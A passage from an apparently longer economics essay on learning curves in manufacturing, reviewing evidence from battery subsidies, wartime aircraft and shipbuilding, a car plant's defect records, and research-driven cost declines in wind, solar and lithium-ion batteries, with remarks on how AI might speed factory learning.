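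The instrument uses differences in subsidies between countries. The United States paid up to $7,500 per car depending on battery size, China paid according to driving range with jumps at certain distances, and other countries had their own rules. A battery maker whose customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster, for reasons unrelated to its factory. From 2016 to 2019, China also limited its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved suppliers, all of them Chinese, which greatly increased those companies' production.

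Barwick and colleagues assume that these policies were unrelated to changes in battery costs. This is plausible for the subsidies, which governments designed for car buyers, but less certain for the approved list, which was meant to help Chinese battery makers. If the same companies also received cheap land or loans at that time, the estimated learning effect would include some of the savings from that help.

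Barwick and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 13% when they used the instrument and controlled only for features of the car. The estimate fell to about 9% when they added a time trend for progress across the battery industry, and to 7.5% when they also allowed for the size of battery plants and car makers' own experience in assembling electric cars.

The estimate differs between drafts. It is 8.6% in an abstract for the *Faculty Workshop* at EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute; 7.5% in the January 2025 draft; and 9.2% in a revised abstract by Barwick and colleagues. All three are far below the 20–28% that studies of industry-wide battery data have found.

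In the January 2025 draft, battery makers' learning accounted for 35.5% of the fall in battery costs and industry-wide technical progress for 39.9%. Car makers' learning, new battery chemistry, cheaper inputs and larger plants made up the rest. The 35.5% share corresponds to a learning rate of 7.5%, so the revised rate would presumably imply a larger share. Technical progress cut costs by about $32 per kilowatt-hour a year, or about 4% of the estimated starting cost of $858. Like the wartime trend, this is a linear time trend that includes whatever the other variables missed, but Barwick and colleagues report that the results hold when they control for each firm's innovation.

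Even a low learning rate can have a large effect when buyers respond to price. Barwick and colleagues simulated the car market with and without subsidies and learning. Subsidies alone raised total sales of electric cars by about 30%. Subsidies and learning together raised them by 170%, which is 60% more than the sum of their separate effects. This is the same feedback between prices, sales and learning as in Nordhaus's model, and it would multiply any saving that AI brought to battery production.

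### Learning from other firms

An experience curve for one company assumes that the company learns from its own output. Companies may also learn from each other, through suppliers, departing employees or taking apart a rival's product. Economists call this a spillover, and where it happens, a company's costs also depend on the industry's total output.

In their posted draft, Barwick and colleagues estimate that a company learns only 4.4% as much from a battery made by a rival as from one it makes itself, and the figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even so, small producers get 56% of their learning from rivals, because their rivals make far more batteries. For example, a company that has made 100,000 batteries while its rivals made 3 million would gain the equivalent of 132,000 batteries' experience from them.

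Based on these numbers, AI might lower costs without anyone making more batteries if it somehow let every company learn as much from its rivals' output as from its own. With an exponent of 0.113, the small company's costs would fall by about 25%. A leader that had made 1.5 million of the 3.1 million batteries would save only about 7%, because it had already learned most of what there was to learn. Each company would get this saving only once, and companies have strong reasons not to share what they learn in their factories.

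Spillovers are stronger in computer chips. Lafond and colleagues report that Irwin and Klenow (1994), who studied memory chips, found that firms learned a lot from rivals, including those in other countries. Experience with one generation of chips carried over to the next in only two of the seven cases. Chip makers may therefore have to relearn a good deal each time they change products, and they could lose experience that an AI system trained on the old process could not fully replace.

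Evidence on learning between wartime shipyards is mixed. Argote and colleagues found only a mild effect, while Thornton and Thompson found that it could be important, though their result depended on how they measured it. Lafond and colleagues added total war production to their regressions as a rough test, and its effect varied between datasets. Ilzetzki's method can't detect spillovers that reached every plant, because it compares plants with each other in the same month. If aircraft makers learned a lot from each other, the effect of extra orders on the whole industry was larger than a third of a percent.

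### How far the estimates fall below 20%

Barwick and colleagues cite learning rates from several other studies. Irwin and Klenow estimated a rate of about 20% for memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Goldberg and colleagues (2024) estimated only 5–8% for the global semiconductor industry from 2004 to 2015. Covert and Sweeney (2022) found 14–29% for wind turbines made between 2000 and 2019. Covert and Sweeney, like Barwick and colleagues, predicted each producer's experience from outside influences on demand instead of using its actual sales.

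The table's "experience alone" column gives the learning rate before the researchers added a time trend and similar controls. The last column applies the main estimate to a product that costs $100 today. At the usual 20% learning rate, the product would cost $51 after three doublings of cumulative output. The table omits Ilzetzki's estimate because it concerns current orders.

| Evidence | Experience alone | Main estimate | $100 product after three doublings |
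|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime labour hours (Lafond and colleagues) | 16% | 14% | $64 |
| Wartime munitions costs (the same) | 7% | 4% | $89 |
| Wartime contract prices (the same) | 12% | 7% | $80 |
| Car batteries, January 2025 draft (Barwick and colleagues) | 13% | 7.5% | $79 |
| Car batteries, revised abstract (Barwick and colleagues) | – | 9.2% | $75 |
| Memory chips, 1974–1992 (Irwin and Klenow) | – | 20% | $51 |
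| Semiconductors, 2004–2015 (Goldberg and colleagues) | – | 5–8% | $78–86 |
| Wind turbines, 2000–2019 (Covert and Sweeney) | – | 14–29% | $36–64 |

Part of the gap from 20% existed before any correction for bias. Wartime munitions had a learning rate of only 7% before Lafond and colleagues added the time trend, perhaps because munitions include many ordinary items that factories already knew how to make. The controls lowered the exponents for munitions, contract prices and car batteries by 44% each.

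The three cuts match so closely by coincidence, since the researchers used different controls and the size of the bias depends on how fast each product's output grows. But they give a rough idea of the correction. Cutting the $100 product's exponent of 0.32 by 44% leaves 0.18, or a learning rate of about 12%. After three doublings, the product would cost $69 instead of $51.

Applying this correction everywhere would be a mistake. The labour-hours exponent fell by only 14%, and the wind estimates reach well above 20% even when predicted experience replaces actual sales. The two semiconductor figures differ by a factor of about three, but they cover different decades and products, so it is unclear whether learning slowed or the later researchers removed more of the other causes.

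## What factories learn as they produce

The learning rates from wartime orders and battery subsidies don't show whether workers got quicker with practice, managers reorganised the line or companies bought better machines. A few factories kept records detailed enough to help answer that.

### Liberty ships

American shipyards built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in large numbers during the Second World War, and the labour needed per ship fell quickly. Rapping (1965) gave the early explanation by adding a term for experience to a production function, a formula that predicts output from labour and capital. According to Mishina's summary, cumulative output explained the gains better than elapsed time, which had no significant effect when the regression included both.

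A production function can separate the effect of learning from that of machinery only if the researcher knows how much machinery there was. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) collected new figures on the shipyards' investment from the US National Archives and found that the estimated learning rate depended on whether the regression included them.

Researchers who lack data on capital investment can easily mistake its effects for learning. Suppose a shipyard gives each worker 40% more equipment every time its cumulative output doubles, and 10% more equipment per worker raises output per worker by about 3%. Labour per ship then falls by almost 10% per doubling even if nobody learns anything, and a researcher without the investment records would report this as a learning rate of almost 10%.

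Thompson also found that some of the labour savings came at the expense of quality. The 1997 draft of the paper measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. It attributed virtually all of the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to added capital, lower quality, new production techniques and changes in how fully the yard used its capacity. The published abstract says only that learning estimates are sensitive to capital and that quality explains part of the gain, which leaves room for some learning. Extra engineering thought could not have produced the gains that came from new equipment, although it might have helped the yards choose and install that equipment sooner.

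### Boeing's bomber plant

The Seattle plant that Mishina studied is a cleaner test, because Boeing stopped adding machines early. It had made 96% of its wartime investment there by the end of 1942. Later additions were mostly warehouses, offices and some small feeder plants in areas with spare workers. Boeing had equipped the plant to build 75 bombers a month, and in March 1944 the plant delivered 362.

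The workers at Boeing's bomber plant did not become more skilled on average. The number of direct workers peaked at 21,083 in February 1942 and then hovered around 17,000. Many experienced craftsmen joined the forces or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with whoever it could find. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, so the plant reached its best performance with people who had mostly held a factory job for a year or two. The bomber didn't get simpler either, since most design changes added guns and other equipment crews had asked for.

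Mishina argues that the savings came mainly from cutting the time workers spent waiting or correcting mistakes. Assembly took about 80% of direct labour, and much of that was rework on parts that did not fit. In one case a machine broke down and a worker finished the job with a hand tool to stay on schedule, which caused trouble for the people who later had to fit the part. Boeing reduced such errors with illustrated instructions, templates and stricter tooling procedures. It also divided the airframe into more, smaller sections so that more people could work on one aircraft without getting in each other's way. The time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from about 1.5 months in late 1942 to half a month in 1944.

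This faster flow left little slack, so a late part could delay the work that depended on it. The production planning and control staff grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, though the later figure includes people working on the newer B-29 bomber. The purchasing group that kept track of outside suppliers grew from 6 to 130.

Mishina then compared three measures of experience: the months since production began, cumulative output, and the highest monthly output the plant had reached. The regressions controlled for current output and equipment per worker. All three measures fitted the data closely until Boeing began replacing the B-17 with the B-29. Hours per airframe rose by about 40% between August and December 1944. Elapsed time and cumulative output can only grow, so both predicted that hours would keep falling, whereas record output had stopped rising. When Mishina put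 record output and cumulative output in the same regression, the effect of cumulative output almost vanished.

In Mishina's estimates, doubling the plant's record output cut hours by about 30%, and doubling its current output cut them by a further 17%. Mishina calls this learning by stretching. When a plant has to produce faster than ever before, it runs into new problems and learns by solving them. Ilzetzki's finding that busy aircraft plants gained most from extra orders fits this account well.

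The regression is weaker evidence than the history of the plant. A growing factory sets a new output record most months, so record output and current output had a correlation of 0.996 for the first 31 months. They diverged only during the cutback, when Boeing was also converting the plant to another aircraft. Mishina concedes that the confusion could have hidden continued learning.

In a comment printed with Mishina's chapter, the economist Ross Thomson accepts Mishina's explanation only for the months after mid-1942. Output per worker-hour grew by about 14% a month before then, while special tools and mass-production methods were still arriving, and by about 4% a month afterwards. At those rates, slightly more of the ninefold gain came before mid-1942 than in the two years after, so new equipment may have had a large part in this famous wartime learning curve.

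Ford took the opposite approach at Willow Run in Michigan, where it built the B-24, a bomber of similar size. It designed a full assembly line with permanent steel dies and complex machine tools before mass production began. The line was very efficient once it worked, but sorting out the technical details took so long that the war ended before the plant reached peak capacity. Better engineers might have shortened the delay, but Ford presumably discovered many of those details only when it tried to run the line.

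### A car plant, defect by defect

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses a year of records from a modern car factory, covering nearly 200,000 cars and several hundred operations on each. The plant had just started to build a redesigned car with a new production process. Its equipment stayed essentially the same all year, so added machinery cannot explain the improvement. The researchers counted defects instead of costs because line speed, which largely determines unit cost, often changed with demand or holidays.

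Defects fell from about 70 per car to 20 in eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year. Each doubling of cumulative output removed about 18% of defects, and the early fall was fast because cumulative output rose a hundredfold in those eight weeks. When Levitt and colleagues added a time trend, the trend was slightly upwards in both the weekly and the daily data, and the effect of experience became a little stronger.

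Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had trained by watching the first shift for a week. Over the year, they averaged 5–10% fewer defects than the first shift. If only the first shift's workers had held the knowledge, the new workers would be expected to start with far more defects. Stations that had problems during the day also tended to have them at night, when different people worked there.

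The plant introduced a second model of the car after 17 weeks and a third 13 weeks later. Both used the same platform as the first, but each started with many more defects than the cars already in production. The second model caught up in four weeks. The third still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, when the others had about 8.

The plant's system for handling problems helps explain this pattern. Workers wrote problems on their team's whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers visited each team and fixed whatever they could at a reasonable cost. Once managers corrected a tool or a procedure, the next shift benefited without learning anything. In the journal version, Levitt and colleagues (2013) conclude that the workers were an important channel for knowledge but did not retain most of it. Absences had a correspondingly small effect, and keeping absenteeism at the level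 of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1%.

A fifth of the stations produced more than 80% of the defects, so a manager with limited time would have known where to look. The most serious faults in finished cars also declined fastest, which suggests that managers were choosing which problems to fix first. The plant got better at preventing defects but not at stopping them from spreading. A defect on one car raised the number of defects on at least the next 15 cars, and this effect was as strong at the end of the year as at the beginning.

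Fewer defects do not necessarily make a car much cheaper. Each defect added about 48 cents to the company's warranty payments in a car's first months, so 60 fewer defects saved about $29 per car. That figure leaves out later repairs, the labour spent correcting faults in the plant, and the value of a better car to its buyer. Even so, an 85% fall in defects clearly does not mean that costs fell by anything close to 85%.

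### Forgetting

Knowledge that outlasts individual workers may still be lost when production drops. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examines Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner, for which labour per aircraft rose again after output fell. An ordinary experience curve can't produce such a rise. Benkard attributed it to lost experience and to a new version of the aircraft, for which only part of what Lockheed had learned on the old one was useful.

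Researchers usually model forgetting by letting a fixed share of past experience disappear in each period. Levitt and colleagues write it as

new experience = δ × (old experience + latest output)

where δ is the fraction that the plant retains. Their weekly data give a δ of 0.965, and their daily data imply about 0.93 per week, so the plant would lose between 3% and 7% of its experience every week. The estimates are loose, because the model barely fits better than a simple time trend.

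Under this formula, a plant that makes the same number of units every week eventually stops improving, because it forgets as much as it learns. Its experience settles at δ/(1 − δ) weeks of output, which is about 28 weeks for the weekly estimate and 13 for the daily one. If the plant then halves its output, its experience gradually halves too, and with an exponent of 0.3 its defects rise by about 23%. Such a plant would behave much like the one in Mishina's account, improving while output grows, levelling off when output is steady and getting worse when output drops.

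Estimates of how quickly the Liberty shipyards lost knowledge vary widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) calculated that only 3.2% of the yards' knowledge remained after a year, and that labour turnover had little to do with the loss. Mishina doubts any explanation that requires people to forget so quickly and constantly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting. It is safer to treat rapid forgetting as a problem in particular plants, especially those that stop and restart, than as a general feature of manufacturing.

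If a factory loses know-how because nobody wrote down why a machine was set a certain way, AI systems that record and retrieve such details could prevent much of the loss. They would help less if the company had to recruit a new workforce or find new suppliers after a long gap in production.

### Repetition and deliberate effort

*Treating Progress Functions as a Managerial Opportunity* (Dutton and Thomas, 1984) distinguishes autonomous learning, which comes with repetition, from induced learning, which comes from deliberate effort by managers and engineers. Learning at both the bomber and car plants seems to have been induced, though at the car plant it relied on workers noticing problems as they repeated their tasks.

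Deliberate efforts to improve production do not always succeed. *Behind the Learning Curve* (Adler and Clark, 1991) found that training and engineering changes in two departments of an electronics company could disrupt production as well as improve it. Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove (2000), in a paper with the same main title, examined a factory's quality projects over about a decade. Projects reduced waste faster when they produced both an understanding of the fault and a remedy that worked on the line, but not when they produced understanding alone. This casts doubt on the hope that AI systems could improve factories mainly by supplying better explanations.

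The clearest evidence for deliberate learning comes from computer chips, where a central measure of progress is yield, the share of chips that work. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that the chip learning curve comes from deliberate work to raise yields rather than incidentally from making more chips. They also found that companies lost some of their knowledge when they moved a new process from development to the factory, because part of it applied only where it was developed. Companies did better if they had dedicated development facilities, kept them near the factory and used the same equipment in both.

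Even deliberate learning takes production time. Chip engineers learn largely through experiments, and random variation in the process can hide the results, as Bohn (1995) explains in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. In yield data from five plants, this variation was high in all but the best.

Suppose an engineer tests a change that raises yield by one percentage point. If yield typically varies by 2 points from one silicon wafer to the next, a reasonably reliable test needs about 60 wafers with the change and 60 without it. If yield varies by 5 points, the test needs nearly 400 of each. A more capable engineer might choose better experiments, or find and remove the source of the variation, but would still need wafers processed on real machines.

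### What better problem-solvers could speed up

In these studies, the most promising use of AI is to ease the shortage of engineering attention. Hatch and Mowery found that introducing new chip processes disrupted learning on existing ones because scarce engineers were drawn away to debug the new ones. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the car plant also moved people and resources to new problems. First-shift defects were about 15% higher than expected while the second shift was starting up, and defects on the first model rose by almost 30% during the launch of the third. If AI systems could do much of the diagnosis, a plant could debug a new product without neglecting its old ones, and engineers might not take two weeks to visit a problem listed on a whiteboard.

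Much of the work at Boeing was also the kind that software might do, such as scheduling, tracking late parts and writing clear instructions. A plant that got this right from the start could skip some of the months Boeing spent on it, and a company could copy good procedures to its other factories. But Hatch and Mowery found losses in moving chip processes, which suggests that such copying would be imperfect unless the factories also had matching equipment.

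Finding the problems is harder to speed up. The car plant spent 17 weeks removing faults from one model before launching a similar one with the same equipment and many of the same people. Its workers still had to relearn a good deal, even though managers had strong reasons to prevent the defects in advance. If Mishina is right about stretching, some problems also appear only when a factory exceeds its previous output, and it needs enough customers to justify trying.

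If the car plant had learned twice as much from every car, it would have reached 20 defects per car after half as many cars. It had probably built somewhere in the low tens of thousands of cars when it actually reached that level, and a shift at full speed made 2,000–2,500 a week, so it would have got there a few weeks sooner. That is a small gain for a car that stays in production for six years, but faster learning matters more to a chip maker, which has to raise yields again with every new process.

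## How much of the cost decline comes from research

Engineers at the car plant and in the chip factories did much of their learning on purpose, but beside a running production line. Companies and governments also pay for research in laboratories and on pilot lines, which are small production lines for experiments. If that research explains most of the historical fall in costs, doing more of it could lower costs before factories double their output. Economists have estimated research's share of the decline by adding research spending to the experience curve. Engineers have split a product's cost into parts and looked for what made each part cheaper.

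### The two-factor curve

The two-factor curve adds a second term to Wright's formula:

cost = A × Z^(−b) × K^(−c)

K is the knowledge stock, meaning accumulated past research spending, and c sets how strongly cost responds to it. If K doubles while cumulative production stays constant, cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−c). Energy economists call this fraction the learning-by-searching rate.

Kouvaritakis and colleagues introduced the curve in 2000 for models of the energy system and measured K by adding up past research spending. Klaassen, Miketa and colleagues (2003), in *Public R&D and Innovation*, refined the measure:

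K this year = (1 − δ) × K last year + research spending x years ago

The lag x is the time between paying for research and using the results, and the depreciation rate δ is how fast knowledge goes out of date. Nobody can observe K, so researchers have to assume values for both. Klaassen and colleagues assumed a lag of two years and depreciation of 3% a year, although published depreciation rates run from 1% to more than 10%.

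The choice of depreciation rate, δ, can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a government has spent $10 million a year on wind research for many decades. At 3% depreciation, its knowledge stock has settled at $333 million, where annual depreciation equals the $10 million added each year. At 10%, the stock is only $100 million. If the government then doubles its budget, after ten years K is 26% larger at the lower depreciation rate and 65% larger at the higher one. If the extra research cut costs by 10%, c must be about 0.45 at the lower rate and 0.21 at the higher, which means a learning-by-searching rate of 27% or 14%. *Mills of progress grind slowly*, a study of onshore wind in seven European countries, also finds that the depreciation rate has a large effect on the estimates.

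### Estimates for power technologies

Klaassen and colleagues fitted the two-factor curve to the investment cost of wind farms in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, mostly in the 1990s. They estimated that each doubling of capacity cut the cost by 5.4% and each doubling of the knowledge stock cut it by 12.6%. Costs started at different levels in the three countries, but Klaassen and colleagues found no evidence that the learning rates differed.

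Taken literally, the exponents of 0.08 and 0.19 mean that raising K by about a third cuts cost as much as doubling all the wind capacity ever installed. But the two-factor formula assumes that research can substitute for output at any scale, so fitting it to data can't test whether that is true.

The knowledge stock also measures research spending, and Klaassen and colleagues describe much spending that taught wind farm builders little. Germany's early programme used aerospace knowledge to build very large turbines, and it failed. Small turbines, which drew on ordinary engineering and shipbuilding, did better. British research went mainly into machines above 3 megawatts, while British subsidies went to medium-sized ones. More than 95% of the turbines in the United Kingdom were imports, mostly Danish, so some of the fall in British costs presumably came from Danish research and factories.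 The stock also leaves out private research, which may have been 75% larger than public research worldwide, so Klaassen and colleagues concede that they might have overestimated the effect of public research.

*Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves* (Jamasb, 2007) covered twelve electricity technologies with global data and counted both private and public spending. Where the data allowed, it also estimated how lower costs raised capacity, to deal with the reverse causality in Nordhaus's model. The table shows six of the technologies.

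| Technology (Jamasb) | Learning by doing, one-factor curve | Learning by doing, two-factor curve | Learning by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, 1980–1998 | 15.7% | 13.1% | 26.8% |
| Offshore wind, 1994–2001 | 8.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Solar thermal power, 1985–2001 | 22.5% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Small hydropower, 1988–2001 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Nuclear (light water), 1989–2001 | 53.2% | 37.6% | 23.8% |
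| Conventional coal, 1980–1998 | 15.1% | 12.4% | 1.3% |

Adding research to the experience curve lowered the estimated learning-by-doing rate for every technology, most sharply for the new ones. Jamasb concluded that an ordinary experience curve overstates learning by doing, and found that it did not matter more than research at any stage of a technology's development.

The direction of the correction is believable, because an ordinary experience curve attributes cost reductions from research to output. The individual rates are much less reliable. Few people would expect nuclear plants to get 38% cheaper with each doubling of capacity. World nuclear capacity grew little in the 1990s, so by Sahal's identity even a small fall in cost produces a huge exponent. The ranking of the two effects is also weak evidence, because it reversed between versions of the paper. In Jamasb's 2006 working paper,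 an earlier version with the same main title, learning by doing was generally stronger than learning by research.

Results for wind power alone are just as unsettled. Lindman and Söderholm (2012), in *Wind power learning rates*, conducted a meta-analysis of 113 estimates of the learning rate from many studies, which range from below zero to above 30%. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007), in *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves*, ran different versions of a regression on the same data from wind farms in four western European countries and got significantly different learning rates.

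*Mills of progress grind slowly* estimates learning rates for the full cost of a unit of wind electricity at only 2–3% per doubling for learning by doing and 7–9% for learning by searching. It found no significant learning in the cost of installing turbines. The gain came from higher capacity factors, meaning that turbines produced more electricity for their size. Klaassen and colleagues had found learning in the installation cost. Both studies found a higher rate for research, but they differ on what it improved.

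### Why research rates come out high

Learning-by-searching rates may exceed learning-by-doing rates partly because of arithmetic. The yearly decline in cost, which output and the time trend already had to share, gets a third term:

m = b × g + c × k + h

Research adds the term ck to the rate of cost decline, where c is the research exponent and k is the growth rate of the knowledge stock. The cost of the $100 product falls at a rate m of 0.112 a year, and its cumulative output grows at a rate g of 0.347. If its knowledge stock doubles every ten years, k is about 0.07. These rates are consistent with an experience exponent b of 0.32 and no effect of research. They are equally consistent with b = 0.16 and c = 0.8, in which case output and research each cause half the decline. They also fit b = 0.16, c = 0.4 and a time trend of 2.8% a year.

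When output and research each cause half the decline, the learning-by-doing rate is 10.5% and the learning-by-searching rate is 43%. Research looks four times as powerful only because its stock grows slowly, so each doubling is credited with many years of falling costs. In wind power, too, capacity grew far faster than accumulated research. A high learning-by-searching rate therefore doesn't show that research caused most of the decline, or that the rate would hold if the research budget were ten times larger.

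Adding a time trend makes the effect of research even harder to isolate, since K is even smoother than cumulative output. The trend could absorb the apparent effect of research as easily as it absorbed that of experience in Papineau's data. Klaassen and colleagues did not include a trend. Jamasb included time only in the capacity equation, and dropped it wherever its coefficient had the wrong sign or was insignificant. Any outside progress in those data was therefore counted as learning from either research or experience.

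Costs also affect research spending. Governments may spend more on research into a technology because it is still expensive, or withdraw funding once companies can manage alone. In *Technology learning in the presence of public R&D*, Ek and Söderholm (2010) therefore modelled European wind research budgets as partly a result of wind power's cost. Without this correction, a regression's estimate of how research affects costs can instead reflect how governments react to high costs.

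Odam and de Vries (2019), in *Innovation Modelling and Multi-Factor Learning in Wind Energy Technology*, used patents, which measure what research produced, instead of research spending. For Denmark, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, they got much the same learning rates with either measure. However, average turbine size moved so closely with the knowledge stock that the regression could not separate the effect of scale from that of innovation. They also could not rule out that cost and capacity both drift like random walks, in which each year's shock has a permanent effect. Two unrelated series that drift this way often look strongly correlated, so they warn that learning curves fitted to such data may be spurious.

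### When output pays for the research

The two-factor curve treats output and research as separate causes, but companies decide how much research to do based on how much they expect to sell. Suppose a process improvement would cost $1 million to develop and would save 50 cents a unit. It pays for itself only if the company expects to make more than 2 million units. A company with orders for 1.5 million won't develop it. If a war or a subsidy raises its orders to 3 million, it will, and its unit cost will fall. A researcher with a perfect instrument for output would correctly find that extra output lowered cost, even though the savings came from research and not from production experience.

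In *What's Experience Got to Do with It?* (2000), Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large producer of specialty chemicals. They found from the company's records and staff that its savings came mainly from many small technical changes worked out by its research and development staff. The company had more reason to pursue these changes for products it expected to sell in large quantities. The usual regression still showed costs falling with cumulative output, as if the company were learning by doing.

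Evidence from one company in one industry can't settle the question for manufacturing as a whole, and chemicals are better suited to laboratory work than aeroplanes are. But the mechanism is general, and it could explain some of the savings that followed wartime orders and battery subsidies. If the orders mattered only because they paid for engineering, cheaper engineering could produce the same savings. If an AI system developed the 50-cent improvement for $100,000, the improvement would be worthwhile at 200,000 units.

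Older evidence from the chemical industry suggests that research may also steepen the experience curve. Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, analysed price changes for 37 products. Cumulative industry output explained falling prices better than calendar time did, and economies of scale had a significant but much smaller effect. The curves were steeper for products with heavier research spending, whereas in the two-factor formula more research lowers the curve without changing b, which sets its steepness.

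Lieberman's result does not have to mean that research raised the experience exponent itself. Say the knowledge stock grows in step with output, so that K is proportional to Z^s for some number s. The two-factor curve then becomes

cost = A′ × Z^(−(b + c × s))

where A′ is a new constant. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a product whose knowledge stock does not grow has a learning rate of 13%. A product whose stock grows half as fast as its output, so that s is 0.5, shows a learning rate of 22%. Its curve looks steeper, but only for as long as its makers keep expanding research along with production. It's also possible that companies spend more on research where improvements are easy to find, in which case the steeper curve attracted the research. And Lieberman observed prices, which competition can push down faster than cost.

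### Progress before production, and its rising price

*Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) identifies 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved substantially before anyone sold them, with no commercial production experience or sales revenue to draw on. Wright's law cannot explain these gains, because cumulative output was zero throughout. The paper traces them to deliberate research, in which scientists created better materials, changed the process for making them, or made the features of a device smaller.

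These cases show that a technology can improve without being produced. They are weaker evidence that manufacturing costs can fall without production, because a laboratory device that performs better may still be very hard to make in quantity. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that costs generally don't follow an experience curve until a technology reaches the market, and may rise at first. Funk and Magee also chose technologies that had improved, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often research without production fails.

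Research has also become less productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the pace of improvement in several fields with the number of researchers behind it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort on chips therefore had to grow by about 7% a year to keep up that pace. They found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

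Percentages are the right measure of progress for the experience curve because the learning rate is a percentage. By a plain count of transistors, researchers have become vastly more productive, since a doubling in the 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip and a recent one adds billions. The two-factor curve also implies that a steady yearly decline in cost requires a research budget that keeps growing. If research spending stays constant, K eventually stops growing, as it did for the government with the $10 million budget, and research stops lowering cost.

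Growing sales can fund that budget. If the $100 product's price follows its cost, each doubling of output with a 20% price cut raises the industry's revenue by 60%. If output doubles every two years, revenue grows by about 26% a year, easily enough to fund research spending that has to grow by 7% a year. When sales level off, falling prices shrink the industry's revenue, research gets harder to fund and the cost decline slows. The industry's costs would therefore fit an experience curve fairly well even if research caused the entire decline.

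### Taking the cost apart

Engineering breakdowns avoid the regression problem by starting from the product. The researcher writes an equation for the product's cost, finds the value of each variable at two dates, calculates how much of the saving came from each, and then judges what caused each one to change.

The third step is complicated because the savings overlap. Suppose a part needs $100 of metal, and its maker halves both the amount of metal and the price per kilogram. The cost falls to $25. Halving the amount of metal saves $50 if it happens first but only $25 if it happens second. The usual solution is to split the total saving of $75 in proportion to the logarithm of each change. The two changes are equally large, so each gets $37.50.

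Nemet (2006), in *Beyond the Learning Curve*, pioneered this approach for solar panels. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, built a fuller version for the years 1980 to 2012, when the cost of a panel fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars. In simplified form, their equation is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) ÷ (power of the panel × yield)

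Plant costs, which include labour, electricity and equipment, fall by about 17% when the plant doubles in size. A panel's power depends on its area and its efficiency, the share of sunlight it turns into electricity.

Solar module efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. Because costs are measured per watt, the rise cut all three kinds of cost by the same proportion. Kavlak and colleagues multiply the logarithm of 13/8, which is 0.486, by an average of each cost over the period: about $3.48 for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for plant costs. They use logarithmic averages so that the contributions add up to the total. The result is close to $6 per watt, or 24% of the $25 fall, and no other variable contributed as much in those years.

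They then assigned a cause to each variable. Changes that required a laboratory or an experimental production line counted as research, which covered efficiency, larger wafers and thinner silicon. Plant size counted as economies of scale. They defined learning by doing as small improvements from routine, repeated production, and attributed only the rise in yield to it. Over the whole period, research accounted for 59% of the decline, scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%.

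Those shares changed over time. The table shows them for each period, based on their assignments and the contributions they list, alongside their colleagues' results for batteries. Columns may not add to 100% because of rounding.

| Cause | Solar panels, 1980–2001 | Solar panels, 2001–2012 | Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 61% | 43% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 30% |
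| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 14% |

The typical solar panel factory grew from 13 megawatts a year in 2001 to 1,000 in 2012, so scale came to contribute about as much to the cost decline as research. Research's 59% share for the whole period mostly reflects the years before 2001, because the breakdown is in dollars and panel costs fell by $25 per watt in those years and only $3 afterwards. Experience curves measure percentage declines, and by that measure the later period contributed about 40% of the total. Weighting the periods that way lowers research's share to roughly 54% and raises that of scale to roughly 30%.

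The breakdown depends heavily on how the researcher writes the equation. For 1980 to 2001, Nemet's model attributed 46% of the decline to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues' model attributed only 8%. Nemet let every cost fall as plants grew, whereas Kavlak and colleagues let only non-material costs fall. Learning by doing had a small role in both models, partly because of how it is defined. Kavlak and colleagues acknowledge that routine production may have helped with wafer size and silicon use. If it had caused all of the change in both, the share attributed to learning by doing would rise from 7% to about 32%.

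They also estimated how much of the decline depended on a growing market. They assumed that half the research was private and that companies did it because government policies had created customers for solar power. On those assumptions, private research, scale and learning by doing account for about 60% of the decline. The figure is rough, but it fits what Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen saw in chemicals. The solar industry's sales had a large effect on costs, most of which did not come from practice on the factory floor.

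### Two answers for batteries

In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the method to the small cylindrical cells used in products such as laptops. They compared typical high-energy cells from 1995–2000 with those from 2010–2015 and estimated that the cost fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour.

Storing more charge in a cell of the same size accounted for 38% of the cost decline, the largest share. Manufacturers used better electrode materials, packed 40% more active material into the cathode and made the inactive foils thinner. Cheaper cathode materials accounted for 18%, and larger plants and other reductions in factory costs for 14%. Ziegler and colleagues attributed 54% of the decline to research, almost 30% to scale and 2% to learning by doing. Advances in chemistry and materials science made up over 90% of research's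 share. Research still came first in nearly every case when they tried extreme ways of assigning causes to the prices of electrode materials and hardware.

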